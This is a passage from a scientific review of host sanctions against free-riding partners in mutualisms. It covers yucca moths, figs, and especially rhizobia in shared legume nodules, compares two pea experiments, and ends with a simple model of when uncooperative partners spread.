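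These figures come from flowers the moths chose, not from an experiment that assigned eggs to flowers, so something else about the crowded flowers could have contributed to their loss. Goto and colleagues point out that poor pollination is an unlikely cause, because flowers with more visits should have received more pollen.

Huth and Pellmyr (1999), in *Yucca moth oviposition and pollination behavior is affected by past flower visitors*, offered female yucca moths either fresh flowers or flowers that another moth had visited. The moths laid fewer eggs in the visited flowers. They also laid fewer in fresh flowers treated with an extract from female abdomens, which suggests that moths leave a scent mark. Huth and Pellmyr propose that selection may favour a strong mark because it protects the first moth's eggs from later visitors.

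The mark offers limited protection. According to *Yuccas and Yucca Moths* (Pellmyr 2003), the second female typically still lays about half as many eggs as the first. The avoidance may also have a cause other than sanctions. Goto and colleagues note that many moths and butterflies spread out their eggs because crowded larvae compete for food.

A yucca moth can also lose her eggs when no moth has overloaded the flower with them. Shapiro and Addicott (2004), in *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms*, found that 95.5% of one moth species' eggs on *Yucca kanabensis* died in dropped flowers. Random dropping would have killed 93.9%, because the plant lacked the resources to ripen more fruit. Selective dropping thus reduced the surviving share from 6.1% to 4.5%, or by about a quarter. A moth's restraint made only a modest difference to her eggs' chances, which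 depended largely on luck.

The yuccas in that study also seemed to respond to damaged ovules rather than to eggs, and damage varied widely for a given number of egg-laying attempts. In *Glochidion*, damage was also associated with flower dropping. Among sampled flowers, 85% of those with one pierced ovule had been dropped, as had all 14 with two. A plant that drops flowers in response to damage will sometimes drop one with few eggs and keep one with many.

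Moths that cause no damage can avoid the penalty. Segraves studied *Tegeticula cassandra*, which lays its eggs less than a millimetre below the surface and leaves the ovules intact. It laid an average of 6.7 eggs per flower, compared with 2.9 for the deeper-laying *T. yuccasella*, and the yucca could not regulate the moth's numbers by dropping flowers. Yet only 5–11% of its eggs produced mature larvae. Mesh bags around the flowers, which kept the air slightly moister, increased survival, while excluding ants made no difference. Drying out probably does more than any sanction to keep this species from eating too many seeds.

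Pellmyr describes two other moth species that no longer pollinate. They escape the penalty by laying their eggs directly into young fruits, after the period when yuccas drop overloaded flowers. Their larvae eat seeds alongside the larvae of the moths that pollinated the flowers. In one study of *Yucca filamentosa*, larvae destroyed three times as many seeds where these cheaters lived with pollinators.

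## Testing for penalties inside a shared nodule

A fig tree that starves a fig starves every wasp inside it. A legume could apply sanctions more precisely, because a nodule contains many plant cells, and two strains that share a nodule usually live in different cells. If the cells that house Fix− bacteria died early while the others survived, the Fix− strain would gain little from sharing a nodule with a strain that fixes nitrogen.

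### How a plant could penalise single cells

Inside an infected plant cell, membranes made by the plant enclose the bacteroids in compartments called symbiosomes. Porter, Dupin and colleagues (2024), in *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis*, report 1,000 to 10,000 symbiosomes per infected cell, each containing 1 to 50 bacteroids. Underwood and colleagues note that in mixed nodules each plant cell holds only one strain, and plant cells with the same strain lie together in sectors.

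The plant cell is therefore a smaller unit than the nodule, and strains do not normally share a cell. The plant could penalise one strain without recognising it if each cell reacted to the amount of ammonia its own bacteria supply. Biologists call this a cell-autonomous sanction. It counts as a whole-unit sanction when the unit is the cell and a within-unit sanction when the unit is the nodule.

Regus and colleagues (2017), in *Cell autonomous sanctions in legumes target ineffective rhizobia in nodules*, looked for such a response under the microscope in two legumes. They gave *Acmispon strigosus*, a wild annual from California, natural strains that differed in how well they fixed nitrogen. They gave *Lotus japonicus*, a common laboratory plant, nearly identical strains that differed only in whether they could fix it. When plants of either species received mixtures, only the cells with ineffective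 bacteria showed signs of programmed cell death, in which a cell dismantles itself. In these cells, the large fluid-filled sacs had collapsed and symbiosomes had burst, releasing their bacteroids. The images also suggested that fewer of the ineffective bacteria survived.

Microscopy can show which cells are damaged, something researchers cannot determine after crushing a nodule. But it does not show how many descendants each strain leaves, which determines whether free riding benefits a strain. To find that number, researchers have to count living bacteria.

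### What a valid test needs

The two strains should differ only in nitrogen fixation. Wild strains also differ in how fast they grow and how well they compete for nodules, so a poor fixer may be rare or common for reasons unrelated to the plant's response. Researchers therefore usually pair a strain with a mutant of itself in which they have disabled *nifH*, a gene for part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Disabling the regulator *nifA*, which switches on other fixation genes, also stops fixation but could change other traits.

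Researchers have to tell the strains apart, usually with coloured proteins or antibiotic resistance. A label can slow the growth of the strain that carries it or, like one of the stains used in peas, make that strain easier to detect. Swapping the labels in half the plants reveals these effects. Underwood and colleagues instead tested the labels separately by inoculating peas with red, green and unlabelled versions of their Fix+ strain. They found no significant difference in how many nodules each version occupied or how much nitrogen it fixed, but with only four plants per comparison, they could have missed a small effect.

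Nodules that hold only one strain provide a baseline, showing whether the Fix− strain can grow well on its own and whether the plant penalises it at all. If Fix− bacteria do as well as Fix+ bacteria in separate nodules, equal numbers of the two in a mixed nodule are not evidence of free riding, because there was no penalty to escape.

Separating the plant's action from competition between the strains is harder. A Fix− strain may be scarce in a mixed nodule because the plant harmed it, because the other strain grew faster, or because fewer of its cells got in. Counts at several dates help distinguish these causes. If the strains start out equally abundant and diverge only once fixation is under way, the plant's response is a more likely cause than a difference in competitiveness. Images of the dying cells add to the evidence. The counts have to come from mixed nodules alone, since an average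 over all the nodules on a plant combines success at entering nodules with success inside them.

### Mimosa shows the clearest penalty

Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, came closest to meeting all these requirements. They inoculated *Mimosa pudica* with two strains of its partner *Cupriavidus taiwanensis* that differed only in their fluorescent label and in whether they had a working *nifH*. When each plant received one million bacteria, half from each strain, only 3% of nodules were mixed. The team therefore increased the dose ten-thousandfold and changed how they grew the plants, which raised the share of mixed nodules to about 20%.

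After 14 days the mixed nodules held similar numbers of each strain. After 35 days they held, on average, about 80 times as many Fix+ as Fix− bacteria. In the low-dose experiment, which compared nodules containing one strain each, the gap was significant from day 21 and reached 28-fold. Sharing a nodule clearly did not protect the Fix− strain. The larger gap in mixed nodules doesn't establish that the penalty is harsher there, because the experiments used different doses and growing conditions.

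To see where the bacteria were dying, Daubech and colleagues stained nodule sections with a dye that marks dead cells. In nodules with only the Fix− strain, bacteroids began to die between days 16 and 21, around the time nitrogenase became fully active in the Fix+ strain. By day 35 they were all dead. In mixed nodules of the same age, the dye marked bacteroids in the Fix− sector but not in the Fix+ sector. The team never found a plant cell that contained both strains.

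The colony counts came from a green Fix+ strain and a red Fix− strain, so the labels could have contributed to the gap. They are unlikely to explain much of it, because the same labelled strains had similar counts at 14 days. In the microscope images, Fix− bacteroids also died in nodules where that strain carried the green label.

In the published peer reviews of Daubech and colleagues' paper, one reviewer questioned whether the plant was punishing anything. Partner fidelity feedback within individual cells could produce the same pattern, because a plant cell whose bacteria supply no nitrogen does badly, and its bacteria do badly with it. The researchers replied that they did not know what killed the bacteria and cells.

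The free rider does worse under either explanation, but the results could differ in other conditions. If the cells run short of nitrogen, ammonia from a neighbouring sector might keep them alive, but it would be less likely to prevent an active response to the bacteria's own failure. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, found signs of an active response in another legume, which represses symbiotic functions and turns on defences when its bacteria do not fix nitrogen. This makes passive starvation less likely to be the whole explanation, although a defence response need not be confined to single cells.

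Ford Denison, another reviewer, objected that the *nifH* mutant was a poor model of a cheater. It fixed no nitrogen, but no evidence showed that it put the saved resources into reproduction, and at 14 days it was no more numerous than the Fix+ strain. A strain that fixed somewhat less nitrogen and reproduced more might not trigger the same response. Denison still thought the penalty was severe enough to outweigh any likely gain from diverting resources.

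### Lotus and Acmispon are harder to interpret

Quides, Stomackin and colleagues (2017), in *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti*, also used closely matched strains. One mutant fixed no nitrogen and another fixed roughly half the normal amount. Neither mutant grew detectably slower than the normal strain in culture, or formed detectably fewer nodules when it was the only strain on a plant. The team inoculated 96 greenhouse plants with mixtures of the normal strain and one mutant, in several proportions, and cultured bacteria from the nodules after four and seven weeks.

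Only 19 of the 97 cultured nodules were mixed. The normal strain's share of the bacteria was significantly higher than its share of the inoculum in one of eight comparisons. In that comparison, it made up 30% of the inoculum and 84% of the bacteria after seven weeks with the non-fixing mutant. In another, where the same mutant had outnumbered it 19 to 1, its share after four weeks was significantly lower than expected.

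These shares do not isolate what happened inside mixed nodules. In the 19-to-1 treatment at four weeks, only one of 12 nodules was mixed, yet the statistical test used three values, so the average must include nodules with a single strain. The counts therefore add little to the microscope evidence that Regus and colleagues found in the same species. They are more useful for judging when to look for penalties, because in greenhouse plants with one strain each, the normal and non-fixing strains had similar populations per nodule at four weeks, but the normal strain had larger ones at seven.

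In *Host control by Acmispon strigosus constrains fitness gains of ineffective Bradyrhizobium symbionts*, Wendlandt, Avelar-Barragan and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment on the Californian annual. They paired three effective natural strains with three ineffective ones in all nine combinations, and gave each combination, mixed in equal parts, to plants from four inbred lines. After six to nine weeks they cultured bacteria from 478 nodules and used antibiotics to identify nearly 39,000 colonies.

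Two of the ineffective strains fell far below the share of about 50% that each would have held if the strains did not differ. Strain 2 made up 2.8% of the bacteria in an average nodule (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 5.0%), and strain 187 made up 1.1% (0.5% to 1.9%). Slow growth does not explain strain 2's low share, because on plants that received only that strain, it reached about six million bacteria per nodule, the highest figure of the six strains and almost 100 times that of the effective strain 138.

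The result for the third strain, CW01, points to competition. It helped plants from two lines grow and did nothing for the other two. If the plants had controlled its share, CW01 should have done better on the lines it helped, but its share did not differ detectably between lines. Its share depended on its competitor and was 7.7% beside one effective strain, 17.5% beside another and 74.5% beside strain 138. These figures may be too low, because when the team rechecked colonies it had first assigned to an effective strain, about half turned out to be CW01.

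Wendlandt and colleagues write in their abstract that ineffective strains always had lower relative fitness than beneficial ones, but CW01's success against strain 138 contradicts this. The figures for strains 2 and 187 have the same limitation as the Lotus counts, because the team picked nodules at random from plants that had received two strains and did not restrict the averages to mixed nodules. A strain that rarely entered nodules would have a low share even if the plant never penalised it inside one. This may have happened with strain 2, since Marco, Talbi and Bedmar (2015), in *Test of Host Sanction Hypothesis in Soybean Plants*, point out that few or none of the nodules were mixed in earlier experiments with strain 2 and strain 49, another effective strain.

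The sampling could also have hidden part of a penalty. The researchers left out nodules that had begun to turn green or brown, a sign of ageing, and these may have included the ones the plant had penalised most.

### Soybean, bean and alfalfa give contrary results

Marco and colleagues tested soybeans with a Fix+ strain and a *nifH* mutant that formed nodules about as well. Four weeks after they gave plants equal amounts of both, roughly a third of the nodules held only the Fix+ strain, a third held only the mutant and a third held both. In the mixed nodules, the numbers of living bacteria per milligram did not differ significantly between the strains (P = 0.32).

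They also did not differ significantly between nodules that held one strain each (P = 0.10). The experiment therefore detected no whole-nodule sanction, so it does not show a free rider escaping one. This result conflicts with both the argon experiment on soybeans and the idea of cell-level penalties. With six plants per treatment and a single harvest, the experiment could have missed a moderate or late penalty. But the result is hard to reconcile with a penalty as large as the 80-fold gap in Mimosa, unless the penalty starts later in soybean.

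Marco and colleagues argue that exposure to argon and oxygen can itself make soybean nodules less permeable to oxygen, so Kiers and colleagues may have measured an effect of the gas. The objection weakens the soybean evidence for sanctions, especially for the proposed oxygen mechanism. It does not apply to the Mimosa experiment, which compared a mutant and a normal strain in the same air.

Underwood and colleagues also cite metabolic evidence against cell-level sanctions, from a soybean experiment that used a laser to sample the chemistry of nodule tissue. Nodules that held only a *nifH* mutant contained more jasmonic acid, a plant hormone associated with stress. In mixed nodules, however, the Fix+ and Fix− sectors had similar, overlapping chemical profiles. This pattern would appear if the plant treated the whole nodule alike, but it might also appear if compounds spread from one sector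 to the other. The experiment also did not measure how many bacteria survived.

The strongest case of a non-fixing strain that does better when it shares a nodule with a fixing strain comes from the common bean. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, Ling and colleagues inoculated bean seedlings with equal numbers of *nifA* mutants and the normal strain. After 30 days, about 40% of nodules were mixed, and in these the mutants outnumbered the normal strain by at least two to one. The plants' nitrogenase activity was no lower than that of plants given only the normal strain.

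The mutants were also the only occupants of about 48% of nodules, while the normal strain was alone in fewer than 15%. This suggests that the mutants were better at entering nodules, before the plant could have responded to a lack of nitrogen. The same advantage may explain some of their surplus in the mixed nodules.

Ling and colleagues also used a *nifA* mutant that can revert to fixing nitrogen. If the plant strongly favoured bacteria that fix nitrogen, the reverted bacteria should have multiplied. Only about 8% of the mutants in nodules had reverted after 30 days, with or without the normal strain present. The researchers concluded that the plant put little selective pressure on the mutants. However, a bacterium that reverts inside a plant cell full of mutants shares that cell's fate, so this test could easily miss a penalty that works cell by cell.

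The evidence from alfalfa is weaker. In *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis*, Checcucci and colleagues studied two cooperative natural strains and an uncooperative one, AK83. Between 27% and 100% of nodules were mixed, and in some of them AK83 multiplied well beside its partner without reducing nitrogen fixation or plant growth. They inferred that sharing a nodule may let AK83 escape a sanction partly or entirely. But the three strains differ in many genes, so AK83 may simply be a good competitor.

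### Why it matters whether bacteroids can reproduce

As Denison pointed out in 2000, killing bacteroids reduces the number of descendants a strain leaves only if those bacteroids could have reproduced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each strain in a mixed nodule has 1,000 bacteroids and 100 undifferentiated bacteria, and that a fifth of healthy bacteroids can grow again after they leave the nodule. Each strain then has 300 bacteria that could return to the soil and multiply. If every plant cell with Fix− bacteroids dies, the Fix− strain is left with 100, while the Fix+ strain still has 300.

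Suppose each strain in a shared nodule has 100 undifferentiated bacteria that can reproduce. If bacteroids can never reproduce, a penalty that harms only bacteroids leaves each strain with the same 100. The plant may still benefit, because it stops feeding cells that give it nothing. But the penalty selects against the Fix− strain only if the damage to a group of bacteroids spreads to their undifferentiated relatives nearby.

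Mimosa falls between these extremes, since about 20% of its bacteroids can resume growth. A reviewer asked which bacteria produced the colonies that Daubech and colleagues counted. If both strains had equal numbers of undifferentiated bacteria, the death of bacteroids alone could cause an 80-fold gap only if bacteroids able to regrow outnumbered undifferentiated bacteria by about 79 to 1. Otherwise, the Fix− strain must also have had fewer undifferentiated bacteria. But these did not die out, since nodules with only the Fix− strain still yielded about five million living bacteria at 35 days, when all their bacteroids were dead.

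The shape of a nodule does not reliably show whether its bacteroids can reproduce. Nodules that keep growing, as in pea, typically have bacteroids that cannot reproduce, but Mimosa nodules also keep growing and their bacteroids can. Porter and colleagues note that some legumes whose nodules stop growing, including peanut and its relatives, have swollen bacteroids that may be unable to reproduce. Anyone applying the argument to a new crop should test whether its bacteroids can regrow.

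This difference could explain why AK83 did well in alfalfa, whose bacteroids cannot reproduce, but it does not resolve the other conflicts. Soybean and common bean, like *Lotus japonicus*, have bacteroids that can generally reproduce, so a cell-level penalty should work in all three. It should not work in pea, yet Wendlandt and colleagues report within-nodule sanctions there, while Underwood and colleagues found none.

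## Two pea experiments that disagree

Wendlandt and colleagues found a sanction inside shared nodules and Underwood and colleagues did not, although their pea experiments were similar. Both teams started from the same nitrogen-fixing strain, *Rhizobium leguminosarum* 3841, and disabled one gene to make a Fix− partner. Both gave peas equal numbers of the two strains and used red and green fluorescent proteins to tell them apart.

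### A penalty that disappeared when aphids attacked

Wendlandt and colleagues wanted to know whether a plant attacked by pests can still sanction its bacteria. They grew 270 pea plants in a greenhouse, using a crop variety, a wild pea from Ukraine and a mutant that cannot form nodules. Four weeks after adding the bacteria, they put aphids on two thirds of the plants for three days. Half of these plants got aphids carrying pea enation mosaic virus, and the other half got virus-free aphids. They harvested the plants about two weeks later.

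Seventy-two of the plants that could form nodules had received both strains, and photographs of their roots showed 1,040 mixed nodules. The researchers measured how much of each nodule each strain covered. On plants without aphids, the Fix+ strain covered 39% more area than the Fix− strain, a split of about 58% to 42%. The difference was larger between single-strain nodules on plants with both strains, where those holding only Fix+ bacteria were about twice as large as those holding only Fix− bacteria.

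Aphids, with or without the virus, removed the difference inside mixed nodules, but Fix+ nodules stayed larger than Fix− nodules in every treatment. Wendlandt and colleagues suggest that defence against aphids interferes with sanctions inside nodules. They also point out that a plant may be able to kill selected cells faster than it can change the size of whole nodules. Two weeks may therefore have been too short for aphids to affect the size difference between Fix+ and Fix− nodules.

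The team also measured the virus in 20 plants that had received both strains and virus-carrying aphids. For each plant they calculated how strict its sanctions were:

strictness = ln(A₊ / A₋)

Here A₊ and A₋ are the average areas that the Fix+ and Fix− strains covered. A value of zero means the plant favoured neither strain, and a 39% advantage for Fix+ gives 0.33. Plants with stricter sanctions inside mixed nodules had accumulated more virus (P = 0.046), but strictness between separate nodules showed no such relationship (P = 0.42).

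This fits a trade-off between sanctions and defence, but the researchers didn't control how strict the sanctions were or how much virus the plants had, and they acknowledge they don't know which affected the other. With 20 plants and a P value so close to 0.05, the relationship could also be due to chance. It is better evidence that the difference disappeared under aphid attack, because the researchers chose which plants got aphids.

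### No sign of a penalty at 28 days

Underwood and colleagues harvested their plants after 28 days, crushed the nodules and ran the contents through a flow cytometer, which passes cells through laser beams one at a time and records their colour and size. Pea bacteroids are much larger than undifferentiated bacteria, so they could count the two forms separately for each strain.

They first used single-strain nodules to identify the signs of a penalty. Penalised nodules contained fewer bacteroids, and their undifferentiated bacteria were smaller, as starving bacteria tend to be. If peas penalised only the Fix− part of a mixed nodule, the Fix− strain should have shown both signs. In 21 mixed nodules from seven plants, the two strains did not differ significantly in either respect.

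Microscope images taken at 35 days agreed with the counts. In some mixed nodules, the plant cells were round and intact regardless of which strain they held. In others, cells with either strain had lost their shape, and some had burst.

The one significant difference was that mixed nodules held more undifferentiated Fix− bacteria than undifferentiated Fix+ bacteria (P = 0.0015). Undifferentiated bacteria are the ones that reproduce, so the free rider had an advantage at 28 days. The cause is unclear, but Underwood and colleagues suggest that once a plant cell starts to fix nitrogen, it may slow bacterial division.

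### Which differences in design matter

The two teams made different choices on almost every point that could affect the result.

| | Wendlandt and colleagues | Underwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gene disabled in the Fix− strain | *dctA* | *nifH* |
| Time from inoculation to harvest | About six weeks | Four weeks, or five for the images of mixed nodules |
| Mixed nodules from plants without aphids | 343 from 24 plants | 21 from 7 plants |
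| What they measured for each strain | Area covered in a photograph | Number of bacteroids, number and size of undifferentiated bacteria |
| Colours swapped between strains | Yes | Not in mixed nodules |

The main weakness of the larger experiment is its choice of gene. *nifH* is needed only to fix nitrogen, whereas *dctA* encodes the transporter that takes up dicarboxylates, the main carbon compounds the plant supplies. A *dctA* mutant therefore loses its main food as well as its ability to fix nitrogen. Wendlandt and colleagues note that such mutants live on other carbon sources and can become about as numerous in a nodule as normal bacteria. Even so, a strain that can use fewer carbon sources might fill less of a shared nodule even when the plant treats both strains alike.

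In separate nodules, the mutant's own defect could not be the whole explanation. Fix− nodules were 20% smaller on plants that also had the Fix+ strain than on plants with the Fix− strain alone. The defect was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the plant or from competition between nodules. The experiment had no equivalent comparison for mixed nodules.

The peas that could not form nodules accumulated less virus when they received the Fix+ strain than the Fix− strain. Neither strain could supply these peas with nitrogen from nodules, so the result is more evidence that the strains differ in other ways.

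The effect of aphids makes it somewhat more likely that the plant caused the 39% gap. If the mutant's diet were the only cause, the gap should have remained when aphids attacked the plants, unless the aphids also changed the mutant's food supply. They could have, because aphids feed on the sap that carries the plant's sugar.

Touching nodules that the software counted as single mixed nodules could also have created a gap. The Fix+ nodule in a touching pair would usually be larger, so a difference between nodules would look like a difference within one. If the strains shared mixed nodules equally, roughly a third of the apparent mixed nodules would have to be touching pairs to produce a 39% gap. But Fix+ nodules also stayed larger on plants with aphids, so this error should have produced a gap there too. The team found no gap on those plants, so touching pairs are unlikely to be the main explanation.

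The smaller experiment could easily have missed a difference of this size. When Westhoek and colleagues stained mixed pea nodules, the Fix+ strain's apparent share of the area ranged from 1.1% to 99%. If its true share varies between nodules with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an experiment with 21 nodules would detect an average split of 58% to 42% less than a third of the time.

The measurements of bacterial size suggest the same problem. In mixed nodules, the strains differed by 511 units on the cytometer's scale, apparently in favour of Fix+ (standard error 267; 95% confidence interval roughly −50 to 1,070). Bacteria in mixed nodules were 2,814 units smaller than those in Fix+ nodules. Underwood and colleagues can therefore rule out a difference of that size between strains within mixed nodules, but not one a third as large.

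Plant age may matter as well. In Mimosa, the penalty in shared nodules was clear at 35 days but not at 14. In *The regulation of the legume symbiosis with nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, Underwood (2025) reports that the carbon supply to a penalised pea nodule drops after about 20 days, but the number of living bacteria collapses only by day 56. A harvest at 28 days therefore comes before most of the damage to the bacteria that reproduce. The 35-day images are evidence against a penalty on single cells that starts soon after day 28, although a moderate difference could go unnoticed without cell counts.

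The two teams also measured different things, and both results could be correct. Area mainly reflects how much plant tissue a strain fills and is a poor guide to how many descendants the strain will leave. In 65 nodules from which Wendlandt and colleagues grew bacteria, nodule size explained only about 14% of the variation in the logarithm of the bacterial count (r = 0.37). But they also cite unpublished work in which a strain's area in a mixed nodule rose with its own count.

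Even a close correlation would not show that equal areas of the two strains contain equal numbers of reproductive bacteria. Suppose the Fix− strain covers 42% of a nodule but has 1.5 times as many reproductive bacteria per unit of area as the Fix+ strain. It would then supply 52% of the nodule's reproductive bacteria, so a plant could give the Fix+ strain more space and the Fix− strain could still have slightly more reproductive bacteria.

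The colours matter most for Underwood and colleagues' finding that undifferentiated Fix− bacteria outnumbered Fix+ ones. The Fix− strain was always green in their mixed nodules, and they set a lower brightness cut-off for green cells than for red ones. Their tests of the labels compared nodule numbers and nitrogen fixation, so would not have revealed a bias in counting cells. Colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Underwood and colleagues report that earlier counts also found more living bacteria in penalised nodules at 28 days.

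Differences in sample size and measurement are enough to explain the conflict. A modest Fix+ advantage in area could go undetected in 21 nodules, even if the Fix− strain has more undifferentiated bacteria. It is less certain that the area advantage is a sanction, because the *dctA* mutant may have caused some or all of it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The simplest way to test the effect of *dctA* would be to put a *dctA* mutant and a *nifH* mutant in the same nodules. Neither fixes nitrogen, so a sanction based on nitrogen should affect them equally. If the *dctA* mutant still covered less area, its inability to take up dicarboxylates would be the likely reason, and part of the 39% gap would not be due to sanctions.

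A second experiment would pair the Fix+ strain with the *nifH* mutant, swap the colours on half of the plants and keep aphids away. At 28, 42 and 56 days, the researchers would photograph each mixed nodule, then crush it and count both forms of each strain. If the strains' shares vary as much as assumed above, about 75 mixed nodules per harvest would give an 80% chance of detecting a 58% to 42% split. The experiment would need more nodules if those on the same plant resemble one another.

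The 56-day counts would be the most informative, because the number of living bacteria in penalised nodules has collapsed by then. If undifferentiated Fix− bacteria became much scarcer than their Fix+ neighbours, peas would have an effective within-unit sanction. If both strains declined together, the sanction would act on the whole nodule.

Measuring the carbon supply to each strain would show more directly what the plant does. Underwood tried this with a gene that makes bacteria produce a blue fluorescent protein when dicarboxylates are available. The blue signal looked much the same in Fix+, poorly fixing and mixed nodules. The method therefore missed even the known difference between separate nodules, so its result for mixed nodules is not evidence for or against sanctions. Underwood suspects that the protein kept glowing after the carbon supply had fallen, or that the bacteria produced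 it all the time. A protein that breaks down quickly could fix the first problem.

Stains that distinguish living from dead bacteria are another option. Chen and colleagues, working with the legume *Medicago truncatula*, used a green dye that enters all bacteria and a red one that enters only those with damaged membranes. Even healthy bacteroids took up some of the red dye, probably because their membranes become leakier as they develop, so the team compared them with bacteroids killed by boiling. Pea bacteroids develop in a similar way, so a test in pea would need the same control.

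None of these measurements shows directly whether the Fix− strain would die out. Westhoek and colleagues propose inoculating plants with both strains and then growing new plants in the same soil for several generations, to see how quickly the Fix− strain disappears. Running the experiment at a low and a high density of bacteria would vary how often nodules are mixed. If sharing nodules protects the Fix− strain, that strain should last longer where mixed nodules are common, although density could affect the strains in other ways.

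### Does penalising the whole nodule stop free riding?

Although peas cannot single out the Fix− strain in a mixed nodule, Underwood and colleagues argue that the strain gains little from free riding because peas penalise the whole nodule. Mixed nodules had fewer bacteroids than Fix+ nodules and more than Fix− nodules. They infer that a mixed nodule produces an intermediate amount of nitrogen, so the plant supports it for longer than a Fix− nodule but eventually penalises it.

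The way they chose nodules exaggerates part of this evidence. They took only the five largest single-strain nodules of each type from each plant, but they took mixed nodules of every size. Mixed nodules would therefore have had fewer bacteroids than the chosen Fix+ nodules even without a penalty. The comparison with Fix− nodules is safer, because mixed nodules contained more bacteroids than even the largest of those. The bacteria in mixed nodules were also smaller, which supports a penalty, although bacterial size may vary with nodule size too.

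Even if the penalty is real, it does not change which strain does better inside the nodule. If a mixed nodule would have released 600 Fix− and 400 Fix+ bacteria, and the plant's penalty halves both numbers, it releases 300 and 200. The Fix− strain still supplies 60% of them, and the Fix+ strain has lost half of its descendants because it shared the nodule with the Fix− strain.

Whether the penalty limits the Fix− strain across the whole population depends on how common that strain is. If both strains are equally common, as they were in the inoculum of both pea experiments, equal numbers of Fix+ and Fix− founders end up in mixed nodules, and penalising those nodules harms both strains equally. Any difference in the strains' overall success then comes only from how well each does in single-strain nodules and how they share the mixed ones.

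When the Fix− strain is rare, however, a penalty on mixed nodules would affect a much larger share of it than of the Fix+ strain. In the earlier example where 1% of founders were uncooperative, 46% of these had a cooperative neighbour, but only about 0.5% of the cooperative founders had an uncooperative one. A rare free rider could therefore do as well as the Fix+ bacterium sharing its nodule and still do worse than the average Fix+ bacterium elsewhere.

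Underwood and colleagues' conclusion may therefore hold for rare strains if the penalty reduces the number of bacteria that leave the nodule, but their counts do not show such a reduction. At 28 days, mixed nodules had about as many undifferentiated bacteria as Fix+ nodules, and Fix− nodules had more than either. The signs of a penalty were in the bacteroids, which cannot reproduce, and in the size of the undifferentiated bacteria. Nodules that hold only a penalised strain lose most of their living bacteria by day 56, but the experiment did not follow mixed nodules that long.

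### Peas compare nodules across the whole root system

The penalty on a mixed nodule also depends on the plant's other nodules. Underwood describes an earlier experiment with an intermediate strain that fixed nitrogen at about half the normal rate. Peas penalised its nodules when a better strain was also present but supported them when the only alternative was a non-fixing strain. Researchers call this conditional sanctioning, as opposed to penalising every nodule whose output falls below a fixed level.

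Underwood and colleagues found the same pattern inside the nodules. After 28 days, nodules with the intermediate strain had about 4.3 million fewer bacteroids on plants that also had the Fix+ strain than on plants that also had the Fix− strain. The plant cells in these nodules also began to lose their shape earlier on plants with the Fix+ strain, by day 35.

In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential of infecting rhizobia*, Underwood and Poole tested whether peas compare only neighbouring nodules. They divided each plant's roots between two pots. Some plants had the Fix+ strain in one pot and the intermediate strain in the other, while others had both strains in both pots. The intermediate strain's nodules were smaller in both arrangements, and separating the strains made no detectable difference. Clustering on one part of the root therefore does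 not protect a poor strain from sanctions.

The intermediate strain can gain by occupying more of the nodules. Underwood and Poole gave peas the Fix+ and intermediate strains in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. The larger the intermediate strain's share of the nodules, the larger its nodules grew. They propose that a plant with few Fix+ nodules cannot get enough nitrogen from those alone, so it has to keep supporting the intermediate ones.

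They measured only the five largest nodules of each strain on each plant, which could create this pattern by itself. The five largest of 150 nodules will usually be bigger than the five largest of 15, even if the plant treats them all the same. However, the size of Fix+ nodules was not clearly related to their number, so this effect was probably small.

Underwood and Poole conclude that a strain that dominates the nodules can escape sanctions. Their data support a weaker claim, because the intermediate strain's nodules came close to the size of Fix+ nodules but stayed smaller. The intermediate strain also supplies some nitrogen. A plant gains less from supporting nodules that supply none, although Fix− nodules in Wendlandt and colleagues' experiment grew larger when the plant had no Fix+ strain.

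Peas can also detect fairly small differences between nodules. Underwood and Poole tested a strain that fixed nitrogen at about 67% of the normal rate. Its nodules were smaller when the Fix+ strain was present than when it was the only strain, but the presence of the intermediate strain did not shrink them. If a nodule's output is proportional to the share of it occupied by Fix+ bacteria, a mixed nodule that is one third Fix− would also fix nitrogen at about 67% of the normal rate, and peas with plenty of Fix+ nodules would probably penalise it. Nobody has tested whether peas would detect a nodule that is only one tenth Fix−.

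These results suggest that free riding becomes safer as the Fix− strain spreads. While that strain is rare, a mixed nodule competes with many Fix+ nodules, and the plant is likely to sanction it. Once most nodules fix little nitrogen, the same mixed nodule may be among the plant's best and keep its carbon supply. Neither experiment tested this prediction, because both teams inoculated their mixed-nodule plants with equal numbers of the two strains.

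## Calculating what a free rider gains and whether it persists

Whether an uncooperative partner gains from free riding depends on how often it shares a unit with a cooperator, how much it loses when it doesn't, and how much it saves by withholding the benefit. The small model below combines these quantities, but it is only an illustration and simplifies a great deal.

### A simple model

Suppose that a partner that gives nothing to the host and suffers no penalty has a reproductive success of 1. Cooperating reduces a partner's success by c, to 1 − c. An uncooperative partner has a success of 1 − S if it is alone in its unit, but 1 if it shares the unit with a cooperator, because one cooperator is enough to protect the whole unit. The share of partners that are alone is a.

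While the uncooperative type is rare, almost all its neighbours cooperate. It suffers the penalty only when alone, so its average success is 1 − aS. It spreads if this is more than a cooperator's 1 − c, which means:

c > aS

As the type becomes more common, its members increasingly share units with one another and lose their protection. Let q be the uncooperative share of the population, and suppose that every shared unit holds two partners. The chance that an uncooperative partner has no cooperator beside it is then a + (1 − a)q. The two types do equally well when S multiplied by this chance equals c, which gives:

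q = (c/S − a)/(1 − a)

The uncooperative type declines above this level because it does worse than the cooperators, and increases below it because it does better. If c is greater than S, the uncooperative type replaces the cooperators entirely.

If the cost c is 0.05 and the penalty S is 0.5, the uncooperative type can spread only when fewer than 10% of partners are alone, because aS is then less than c. If 7% are alone, as in the fig *Ficus popenoei*, aS is 0.035, and the type can spread until it settles at (0.1 − 0.07)/0.93, or about 3% of the population. If 24% are alone, as in *F. nymphaeifolia*, aS is 0.12 and the type cannot spread.

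An uncooperative partner's average gain is small even where its type spreads. When 7% of partners are alone, a rare uncooperative partner does 0.05 better than a cooperator in a shared unit and 0.45 worse when alone, for an average advantage of 0.015.

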